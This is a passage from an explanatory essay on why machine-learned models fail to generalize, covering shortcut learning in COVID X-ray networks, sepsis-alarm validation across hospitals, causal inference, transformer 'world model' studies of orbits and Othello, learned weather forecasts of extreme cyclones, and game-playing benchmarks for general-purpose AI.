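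Like the HackAtari researchers, DeGrave and colleagues then altered individual cues. When they swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds. Simpler models and stricter labels did not remove the loss of accuracy, so shortcuts are the most likely explanation.

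Collecting the positive and negative images in the same region didn't solve the problem either. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images and poorly elsewhere. The positives and negatives still came from separate collections, made at different times.

Some shortcuts work in many hospitals. A network can recognize a patient's sex and position from X-rays anywhere, and if either is related to COVID-19 in both the training data and a new hospital's data, using it will raise the score on both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that a good score at a new hospital does not prove that a system has learned to recognize the disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with chest tubes. A network may learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have not been treated yet.

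Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used programs that each test for one kind of shortcut. It reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. Such a check can only rule out the cues it tests for.

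### Equal test scores, different models

In the pneumonia study, training favoured the shortcut because it raised the test score. Training can also produce a bad model when a good one would score just as well. For example, if two measurements always agree in the training data, a model can rely on either one, and its held-out score doesn't show which will still work at another hospital.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random numbers that set some of their starting weights.

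The versions scored similarly on the types of camera used in training. On a new type, their scores varied more, and the smaller number of test images would not easily explain the whole increase. D'Amour and colleagues looked closely at two of the versions. Their predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease about equally well on each familiar camera type, but differed markedly on the new one. A developer who trained only one version could not tell which behaviour it had.

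In a larger experiment with everyday photographs, fifty networks trained by the same process averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Their scores on ordinary images gave little indication of which networks would do best on pixelated ones.

The evidence is weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Ten versions varied in their accuracy on different skin types, but chance could explain most of the variation. It looked more systematic for one of the darker types, but D'Amour and colleagues describe even that result as exploratory.

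If several models have equal test scores, developers can choose the one that performs best on new cameras or particular groups of patients without losing accuracy on the original test. But they have to know which conditions matter and collect images for each one.

### A sepsis alarm across hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. External validation tests a system on data from places or times not used to build it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, cite several external validations, including one from 2021, that found the model poor at separating high-risk patients from low-risk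 ones. AUC measures this separation, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Wong and colleagues think one reason may be that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so some of the model's accuracy could come from the doctor's own judgement, and alerts based on that judgement would be little use as warnings.

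In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems that had tuned it, using the scores it produced in real time between 2023 and 2025. Patients developed sepsis in 3.3% of the 227,091 hospital visits studied. For comparison, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases that the model could score.

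| Health system | Sepsis rate among scored visits | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four sites. Only 7–14% of the patients the old version flagged developed sepsis. But about three-quarters or more of the new version's alarms were still false.

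Michigan would miss more cases of sepsis if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more false alarms if it used Michigan's threshold of 14. Wong and colleagues suggest that sites differ because the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres with more complex patients, whose sepsis often starts later. Prevalence does not explain the differences, since MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis but a higher share of correct alarms than Michigan.

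The 60% figure also leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria before the model could give a reliable score, because in the first hour it needs a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The study may overstate the new version's accuracy because the alerts were live and could have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. The overall rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which is some evidence against this. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version.

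### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In Thailand, Google worked with the Ministry of Public Health to test a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed its use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They found that the clinics' surroundings and social conditions affected both the program's performance and the nurses' work. A test on stored photographs leaves out most of these effects. For example, a program that is accurate on good images can still send many healthy people to a specialist if a clinic's photographs are often too poor to read.

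*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later, larger study of 7,651 patients in the national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The program read each photograph during the visit and recommended whether to refer the patient. It was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening retinopathy. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with unreadable photographs or poor vision as well as those with signs of disease.

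This is good evidence that a learned system can work in ordinary clinics, but when most patients don't have the disease, accuracy alone is a poor measure of how many cases the system catches. Retina specialists also checked every image as a precaution, so the study does not show how safe the system would be without them.

### The asthma patients who looked safe

A system can also predict correctly and still be dangerous to use for treatment decisions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of the project's programs learned a readable rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

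Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. If doctors had kept these patients at home because the system predicted a low risk of death, they would have withheld the treatment that lowered that risk.

Suppose 5% of the asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 10% of other patients die. The model's prediction of 5% for asthma patients is accurate on a held-out test, and would be accurate at another hospital with the same policy, because the patients in both tests receive intensive care. The prediction fails only when someone acts on it by sending asthma patients home. This causes a concept shift, in which the death rate for the same kind of patient rises from 5% to 20%.

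How good the model is therefore depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that a pneumonia model like this suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and the records provide that information.

On one of the project's datasets, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew several ways to correct the networks' treatment of asthma, but could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have looked safe because they received extra care. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find the weight responsible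 and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later built a more accurate model that people could still read, using records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each fact about a patient, plus a few curves for pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. It also rated asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains all three. It gave lower risk scores to patients with no recorded result for a blood test of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who seem healthy. That pattern would disappear if a hospital began testing everyone.

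Being able to read a model helps people find such errors, but they still have to work out the right correction. Setting the weight for asthma to zero treats asthma as harmless, although patients who have it face a much higher risk outside hospital. A positive weight is better, but the records don't show how large it should be.

### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Local validation is the most direct remedy. Before doctors see any alerts, a hospital can run a system on its own patients, compare the scores with their outcomes, and choose a threshold. This would reveal a prevalence shift and most losses of accuracy, but it takes many cases of the disease. With 39 pneumonia images from Indiana, the pooled network's AUC there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Local validation also cannot detect a shortcut that works at that hospital, or the asthma problem.

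Retraining on local patients lets a model adjust to different inputs and to a different relation between inputs and outcomes. If a hospital has few cases of its own, it can combine them with the developer's. Ben-David and colleagues show that the best weight for the local cases depends on the number of cases from each source and how much the two settings differ. Even after retraining, outcomes remain harder to predict at some hospitals than at others. All four health systems in the sepsis study had tuned the model, and their results still varied widely.

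A system can also lose accuracy without moving to another hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a network for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays. Its AUC fell from 0.76 on its original data to 0.67 on data from a second set of patients at the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer. A hospital therefore needs to keep monitoring a system after it passes its first local test.

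Monitoring gets harder once doctors act on the model's output. Suppose 26 of every 100 patients a sepsis model flags would develop sepsis without prompt treatment, and treatment prevents it in 10 of them. The records will show only 16 correct alarms, so successful treatment will make the model look less accurate. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it may learn that such patients are at fairly low risk, the same mistake as in the asthma case. Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution. Running the old and new sepsis models side by side without showing doctors the alerts would have given a cleaner comparison, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

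More varied training data probably helps, although a pooled test score can exaggerate by how much. On the Indiana images, the network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.725 for the NIH alone. The Indiana set had so few cases that the improvement could be due to chance. Developers can make the hospital's identity less useful for prediction by balancing how common the disease is in each source, as the experiment with equal rates showed. They can also test on a hospital that contributed no training data. The pancreatic cancer program in the previous section did well in a study that included centres in two countries that contributed no training data, so failure in a new place isn't inevitable.

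Some systems also refer cases to a professional when their predictions are uncertain. This would not have protected the asthma patients if the model had predicted with high confidence that they were at low risk. More records of the same kind would not have helped either, because nearly all the asthma patients in them would have received intensive care. Finding out how such patients fare without it would mean withholding it from some of them, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

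## How predicting from past data differs from scientific understanding

The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk accurately predicted what would happen under the usual care, but it could not predict what would happen if doctors changed that care. Johannes Kepler's rules for planetary motion had a similar limit. In the early 1600s he found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the square of the time it takes to orbit is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. These rules predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but they contained no forces or masses, so they could predict little besides orbits like the ones Kepler had studied.

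Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, gives the force between two bodies with masses *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> at a distance *r*:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

*G* is a constant. Kepler's rule about distances and years follows from this law. A planet on a circular orbit of radius *r* and period *T* accelerates towards its star at 4π²*r*/*T*², and the gravity of a star of mass *M* supplies an acceleration of *GM*/*r*². Setting the two equal gives

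$$T^2=\frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,r^3$$

Under Newton's law of gravity, the constant in Kepler's rule depends on the star's mass. A planet at the Earth's distance from a star twice as heavy as the sun would have a year of 365/√2 days, or about 258 days. A formula fitted only to the sun's planets can't predict this, because all the data come from one star. Newton's law also covers falling stones, tides, and satellites that nobody had yet launched.

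### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Each level needs more knowledge than the one before.

A question about association concerns how often *y* occurs among cases with *x*, written *P*(*y* | *x*). For example, a lender can use past records to find how often borrowers with a 6% interest rate default. A question about intervention concerns how often *y* would occur if someone set *x*, regardless of what usually determines it. Pearl writes this as *P*(*y* | do(*x*)). The earlier question of how risky borrowers would fare at a 6% rate is an example. A counterfactual question concerns a case that has already happened, such as whether a borrower who defaulted at 14% would have repaid at 6%.

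Even a perfect experiment can't always show what would have happened to the same people under a different treatment. Suppose a lender assigns interest rates at random, and 4% of borrowers default at a 6% rate and 10% at a 14% rate. If a lower rate never causes anyone to default, everyone who defaults at 6% would also default at 14%, so the lower rate would have prevented six of every ten defaults at 14%. If instead no borrower would default at both rates, it would have prevented all ten. The experiment would produce the same figures in both cases, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how interest rates affect people. The first assumption is much more plausible here.

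Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that, in almost every causal system, data from one level of the hierarchy do not settle all the questions at the next. The theorem limits what both people and programs can learn from data without further assumptions. Newton, who could not experiment on planets, reasoned from observed orbits to untried cases by assuming that one simple law governs planets, moons and falling objects.

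### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would make the same step from orbits to forces. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. A transformer is the type of network behind large language models. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

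The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a smaller dataset, for the new task of predicting the gravitational force on a planet. If the network already predicted orbits by calculating forces, it should have learned this task from a few examples. But when it was given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, its predictions were poor.

For a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The search found a different wrong law each time. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), and three of the five left out distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that copied its answers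 from the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions on all five samples, so the task was possible and the search could find the right law.

The network was not using Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. However, their appendix describes all five samples as predictions of one fine-tuned network, so the predictions may instead follow no short formula, in which case the search for a formula would return a different bad fit for each sample.

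Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a broader test, the inductive bias probe. A method's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to learn when several fit the data. The probe compares that tendency with a world model. A world model describes an environment's states and how they change, and people can use it to answer new questions. For planets, the state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

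The researchers make up many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and compare the copies' answers on new inputs. Write *φ*(*x*) for the state behind input *x*, and *f<sub>D</sub>* for the network after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. When the states form a finite list and the answers are yes or no, the probe measures

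$$\text{respect}=\Pr\big[f_D(x)=f_D(x')\;\big|\;\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{distinguish}=1-\Pr\big[f_D(x)=f_D(x')\;\big|\;\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

A network that relies on the state should give the same answer to inputs that share a state, and often different answers to inputs that do not. Both need to be measured, because a network that answered "yes" to everything would always give the same answer to inputs that share a state, but would not distinguish between states. For orbits, where the state varies continuously, the test compared the similarity of the network's answers with the similarity expected if it used the state. After fine-tuning on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

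Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks' predicted moves were almost always legal. On scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. The same design without any training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks tended to treat two different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still got the set of legal moves right, which was all its original training had required.

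The Othello transformer could still use what it had learned on another task. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that had not trained on games. A low score on the probe is therefore evidence that a network does not extrapolate from the full state, but its knowledge may still be useful for other tasks.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York City. A network trained on efficient routes found a valid way to the destination nearly 100% of the time, but only about two-thirds of the time when the researchers forced it to take a detour at about 1% of turns. The street map they reconstructed from its directions contained streets that do not exist. Networks trained on random wandering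 did better with detours, probably because wandering covers many more of the positions a driver can reach by a wrong turn.

### Getting a transformer to learn forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Instead of giving the network positions as numbers, Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own code. The codes started out random, so the network had to learn from examples which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to recover the positions from the codes, they got an *R*² of about 0.86. A network with such imprecise positions can't work out distances accurately, let alone forces.

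They made three changes in their own, simpler simulations. First, they gave the network positions as continuous numbers. Second, they added random noise to the past positions during training, because without it small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Third, they varied how many past positions the network could see. They also used probes like those in the AlphaZero studies to look for physical quantities inside the network.

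| Past positions visible | *R*² for force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A network with a memory of two positions represented Newton's forces almost perfectly. A network with a memory of 100 positions represented Kepler's ellipses instead, and its long-range predictions were more accurate. A developer choosing between them by test score would therefore have picked the second.

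It is easy to see why two positions lead to forces. Write **r**(*t*) for the planet's position at time *t*, *h* for the time between observations, and **a** for the acceleration. If *h* is small,

$$\mathbf r(t+h)\approx 2\,\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-h)+h^2\,\mathbf a$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. For a circular orbit of radius 1 and a step of 0.2, in the units Liu and colleagues use, the straight-line guess misses the next position by 0.04. Adding the acceleration reduces the miss to about 0.0001. A network given only two positions must compute something very close to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, to predict accurately.

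By restricting the memory to two positions, the fix builds in the assumption that a planet's position and velocity are enough to determine its motion, which is a central part of Newton's mechanics. The network still had to learn the inverse-square law. Liu and colleagues call their assumptions minimal, and dependence on the immediate past is common to much of physics. But someone studying an unfamiliar system would not know in advance how much memory to allow.

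The simulations were also easier than the originals because every planet orbited a star of the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the star's mass tenfold. A network would need at least three positions to infer the star's mass, since a planet can pass through the same two points around a heavy star or a light one. So the two-position network learned the pull of one star at each point in space, but not how that pull depends on mass.

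In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to fine-tuning as a test because it changes the network being tested. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits, froze it, and fitted a linear formula to estimate the force from its internal numbers. On 50 test sets outside the training range, these estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91. After fine-tuning on the force task, the network's own predictions correlated at 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of speed and distance, which the researchers attribute to a fine-tuning dataset in which every star had the same mass.

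That explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system. It fits the five wrong laws less well, because for those Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. The readings from the frozen network were also off by about 25% on average, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from them contained an inverse-square term plus a leftover term. That formula is much closer to Newton's law than cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)) is, but it is still an approximation.

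Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernovas, but the networks predicted them badly. A formula fitted to a frozen network estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of 140%, but fine-tuning on that task cut the error to 18%. The fine-tuned network had evidently learned the task from the new examples. Fitting a formula to a frozen network is therefore the better way to find out what the network already contains, while fine-tuning shows what a user would get by adapting it. The orbit network seems to have contained rough information about forces that ordinary fine-tuning did not use.

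### Learned and physics-based weather forecasts

Learned and physics-based models are both used to forecast the weather. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture between them. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They predict how the whole atmosphere will change over the next 6 or 12 hours, then use that prediction to make the next one.

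Learned weather models have done very well on average. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that they have outperformed the best physics-based models on global weather up to ten days ahead, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster once trained. But these averages mostly reflect ordinary weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading learned models made larger errors than the main European physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

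Sun and colleagues tested whether a learned model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained versions of FourCastNet, a model from the chip company Nvidia, on different selections of weather data from 1979 to 2015, then tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

| Cyclones removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
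|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| None of Category 3–5, but a random 25% of other weather | About the same |
| Category 3–5, worldwide | Far too weak |
| Category 3–5, in one ocean basin only | In between, for storms in that basin |

The second version shows that the smaller amount of training data was not the cause. In a typical case, Hurricane Lee in 2023, winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Versions trained on strong cyclones forecast this fairly well, though about a day late. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first, then recover slowly. Pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, and this version's forecasts barely went below the lowest tropical pressure in its training data.

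The model's average scores showed none of this. The version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones, and even the tracks of the strongest ones. A forecaster could not have told from those scores or from the forecasts themselves that the model would miss a devastating storm.

The results for single ocean basins are more encouraging. A version trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific still forecast that all the Category 5 storms there would intensify, and it matched the full version on 3 of 13. It must have learned this from strong cyclones elsewhere. Deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although the training data for every version included plenty of them. Those storms draw their energy from a different source, so pressure and wind are related differently. Sun and colleagues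 conclude that FourCastNet can apply what it learns in one region to another where storms work alike, but cannot apply what it learns from weak storms to strong ones.

They also checked whether the forecasts respected the balance of forces that holds a cyclone together. Away from the surface, the inward push of pressure roughly equals the outward effects of rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

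Here *V* is the speed of the wind circling the centre at distance *r*, *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure, *g* is gravity, and *f* represents the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts did not satisfy this balance, whether or not the model had been trained on strong cyclones. So a learned model can forecast a storm's strength fairly well even when its forecasts violate one of the main physical relations in the storm.

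The experiment used only one model, which is no longer among the best. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares newer learned models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, with the equivalent physics-based system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that could be compared, the learned model FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based system did. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, did so for 78%. Both models' advantage was larger around cyclones than over the world as a whole, so it didn't come only from ordinary weather.

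Both models still underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based system came within 10%. But once Chalumeau and colleagues corrected for the overall difference in strength, the models reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure. The study is consistent with the removal experiment, because the newer models had trained on strong cyclones and most storms in 2025 probably resembled earlier ones. The training objective also gives little weight to cyclones, which occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations.

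Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers on the removal experiment, told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that learned models perform poorly on events missing from their training data, which typically cover only about 40 years. His team is developing a method that passes information back and forth between learned and physics-based models. The physics-based models can supply examples of storms that are possible but have not happened yet.

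### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems describe what a system must know about its environment if it can cope with a wide range of changes or goals.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that chooses an action to maximize its expected score, which depends on a network of variables that affect one another. Someone intervenes on those variables and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent picks a new strategy. If the agent's strategy is the best possible after every intervention in a broad class, its strategies contain enough information to reconstruct the causal network, including the probabilities. If they are only nearly the best, an observer can recover the network approximately, and the errors shrink as the agent gets closer to the best score.

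The proof assumes that the agent's action does not affect the other variables that determine its score. This excludes many real decisions, such as setting a loan's interest rate, which affects whether the borrower can repay. The proof also assumes that the best action is not the same in every environment, and it leaves out a negligible set of exceptional networks. The theorem requires the agent to respond well to a far wider range of changes than anyone tests in practice.

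*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that act over many steps. Suppose an observer wants to know *p*, the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a particular result. The observer gives the agent a choice of two goals over *n* attempts, to get that result at most *k* times or to get it more than *k* times. A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, and its first move shows which one it picked. If *n* is 100 and the agent's choice switches when *k* is near 30, then *p* is about 0.3. An observer who repeats this for every state and action can build a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices alone.

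Let *δ* be the agent's failure rate, so that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible probability. The estimate *p̂* then satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With *p* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07. The bound tightens as goals get longer. The paper shows that no such guarantee exists for agents that pursue only immediate goals.

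This theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that the rules do not change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Above all, it assumes that the agent performs well on every goal up to a given length. AlphaZero has only one goal, to win, and a model that predicts sepsis or the weather pursues no goals. The theorem therefore implies nothing about what those systems have learned.

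A "world model" here only has to give the probability of every result of every action. A huge table of those probabilities would qualify, though it would not be a compact law like Newton's. The programs that failed to learn Nim's winning rule had a perfect world model in this sense, because their search used the exact rules of the game.

### Different in kind, or a matter of degree

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. In both, general laws and the facts of a case imply an outcome, and the main difference is whether people already know the outcome. The standard objection is that a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. A drop in air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle back up would not prevent the storm. Someone who had only barometer readings and storm records could become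 an excellent forecaster without learning either fact.

People who think understanding differs in kind from prediction can point to several of the results above. Liu and colleagues argue that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient, and the network that fitted ellipses supports this view, since it predicted better than the one that represented forces. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) adds that networks can make fairly accurate short-term predictions of simulated systems and still break basic physical laws. In trajectories generated by one type of network, energy fluctuated 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true ones. These ratios exaggerate the error because energy in the true trajectories is almost perfectly constant, but conserving energy approximately is still different from following a conservation law.

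Others see the difference as one of degree. The philosopher James Woodward treats explanation as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and one theory can answer more of these questions than another. If understanding required an exact and universal law, neither Newton nor meteorologists would have it. Newton's law of gravity gets the slow turning of Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 seconds of arc per century, an error that Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained. Physics-based weather models rely on approximations tuned to data, especially for clouds smaller than their grid cells.

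The best recent evidence for this position comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers further trained six models that generate video from an image, using 5,206 simulated clips of a ceiling lamp swinging in an earthquake. The loss function measured only how well the models reproduced the clips and contained no physics. Halfway through new clips, the researchers halved the shaking, stopped it or switched it to another pattern. The best model, Wan, followed 60 of 63 changes accurately.

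These are questions about intervention, and the model could learn to answer them because the shaking in its training clips did not depend on how the lamp was moving. Each clip was therefore in effect a small experiment, unlike a lender's record of a past loan.

Li and colleagues also tested a subtler effect. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. To a good approximation, its period is

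$$T\approx T_0\left(1+\frac{\theta^2}{16}\right)$$

where *T*<sub>0</sub> is the period of a very small swing and *θ* is the largest angle, in radians. The period at 60° is about 7% longer than at 10°. In the training clips, this effect and others of the same order made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, so a model could have ignored them at almost no cost. Five of the six models nevertheless reproduced the longer period after seeing two seconds of earlier motion. The test was fairly lenient, since a model passed if its period was closer to the true one than to that of a simplified pendulum whose period never changes.

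Both positions seem partly right. Questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals differ in kind, and no amount of data at one level is enough to answer every question at the next. But a system may answer some higher-level questions correctly and fail on others, as Sun and colleagues found even for one type of storm. How much a system understands therefore depends on which questions it gets right, and researchers have to test those separately. For example, Hunyuan, one of the video models, left a lamp hanging motionless in the air when it was given a single image of the lamp held out at 60°. It made the lamp swing when it was given two seconds of video of a real swing that ended in the same position, and the period correctly lengthened for wider swings.

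## Whether general-purpose models escape the limit

The game programs, sepsis alarms and weather models in earlier sections each learned one task, and many of them did badly when that task changed. A large language model trains on a vast range of text, and often on images and computer tasks, so far fewer questions should fall outside what it was trained on. Unfamiliar games test this well because researchers can invent a new one, score it exactly and have people play it too.

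Work on general game playing began long before language models. A group at Stanford University hosts competitions in which a program receives the rules of an unknown game and has to play it. Plaat explains that these programs generate their input and output formats from the rules, whereas people had to design AlphaZero's by hand. But somebody still has to write the rules in a formal language for these programs, while a person who downloads a game usually works out the rules by playing.

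### A hundred new games

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, compared seven general-purpose models with 106 people on 100 games. They took popular titles from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam, had a language model write a small browser version of each, and had people play the results and ask for corrections. The code was new, but people who compared the copies with the originals rated their mechanics as very similar.

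Each person played ten games for two minutes each. The models could not react in real time, so the game paused after every second of play while the model processed recent screenshots, a description of the game and its own notes, and chose its next moves. Two minutes of play often took a model more than 20 minutes.

With the median person's score set at 100, the best model's geometric mean score was 8.5. Very low scores pull down a geometric mean sharply. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 20 on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 7, though its ordinary average would be about 13. The real results were roughly similar. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and reached 10–30% of the human level on most of the others. They beat the median person on a few easy games where a simple strategy was enough.

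Slow reactions explain little of the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games that need little coordination. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules. But the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and later models have improved a great deal on a related test.

An older result had already hinted that improvement might come from training models to reason at length before answering. In *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025), models trained this way won 31–36% of newly generated games, while ordinary language models won 7.5–9%. Both kinds of model usually lost, which isn't surprising because their opponents were programs that had practised those very games, so the fourfold difference between them is more informative than the losses.

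### ARC-AGI-3 and the importance of memory

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games that are not described to players. Players have to discover by acting what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135. This means that at least one person solved each game, not that everyone solved all of them. OpenAI estimates from the play logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

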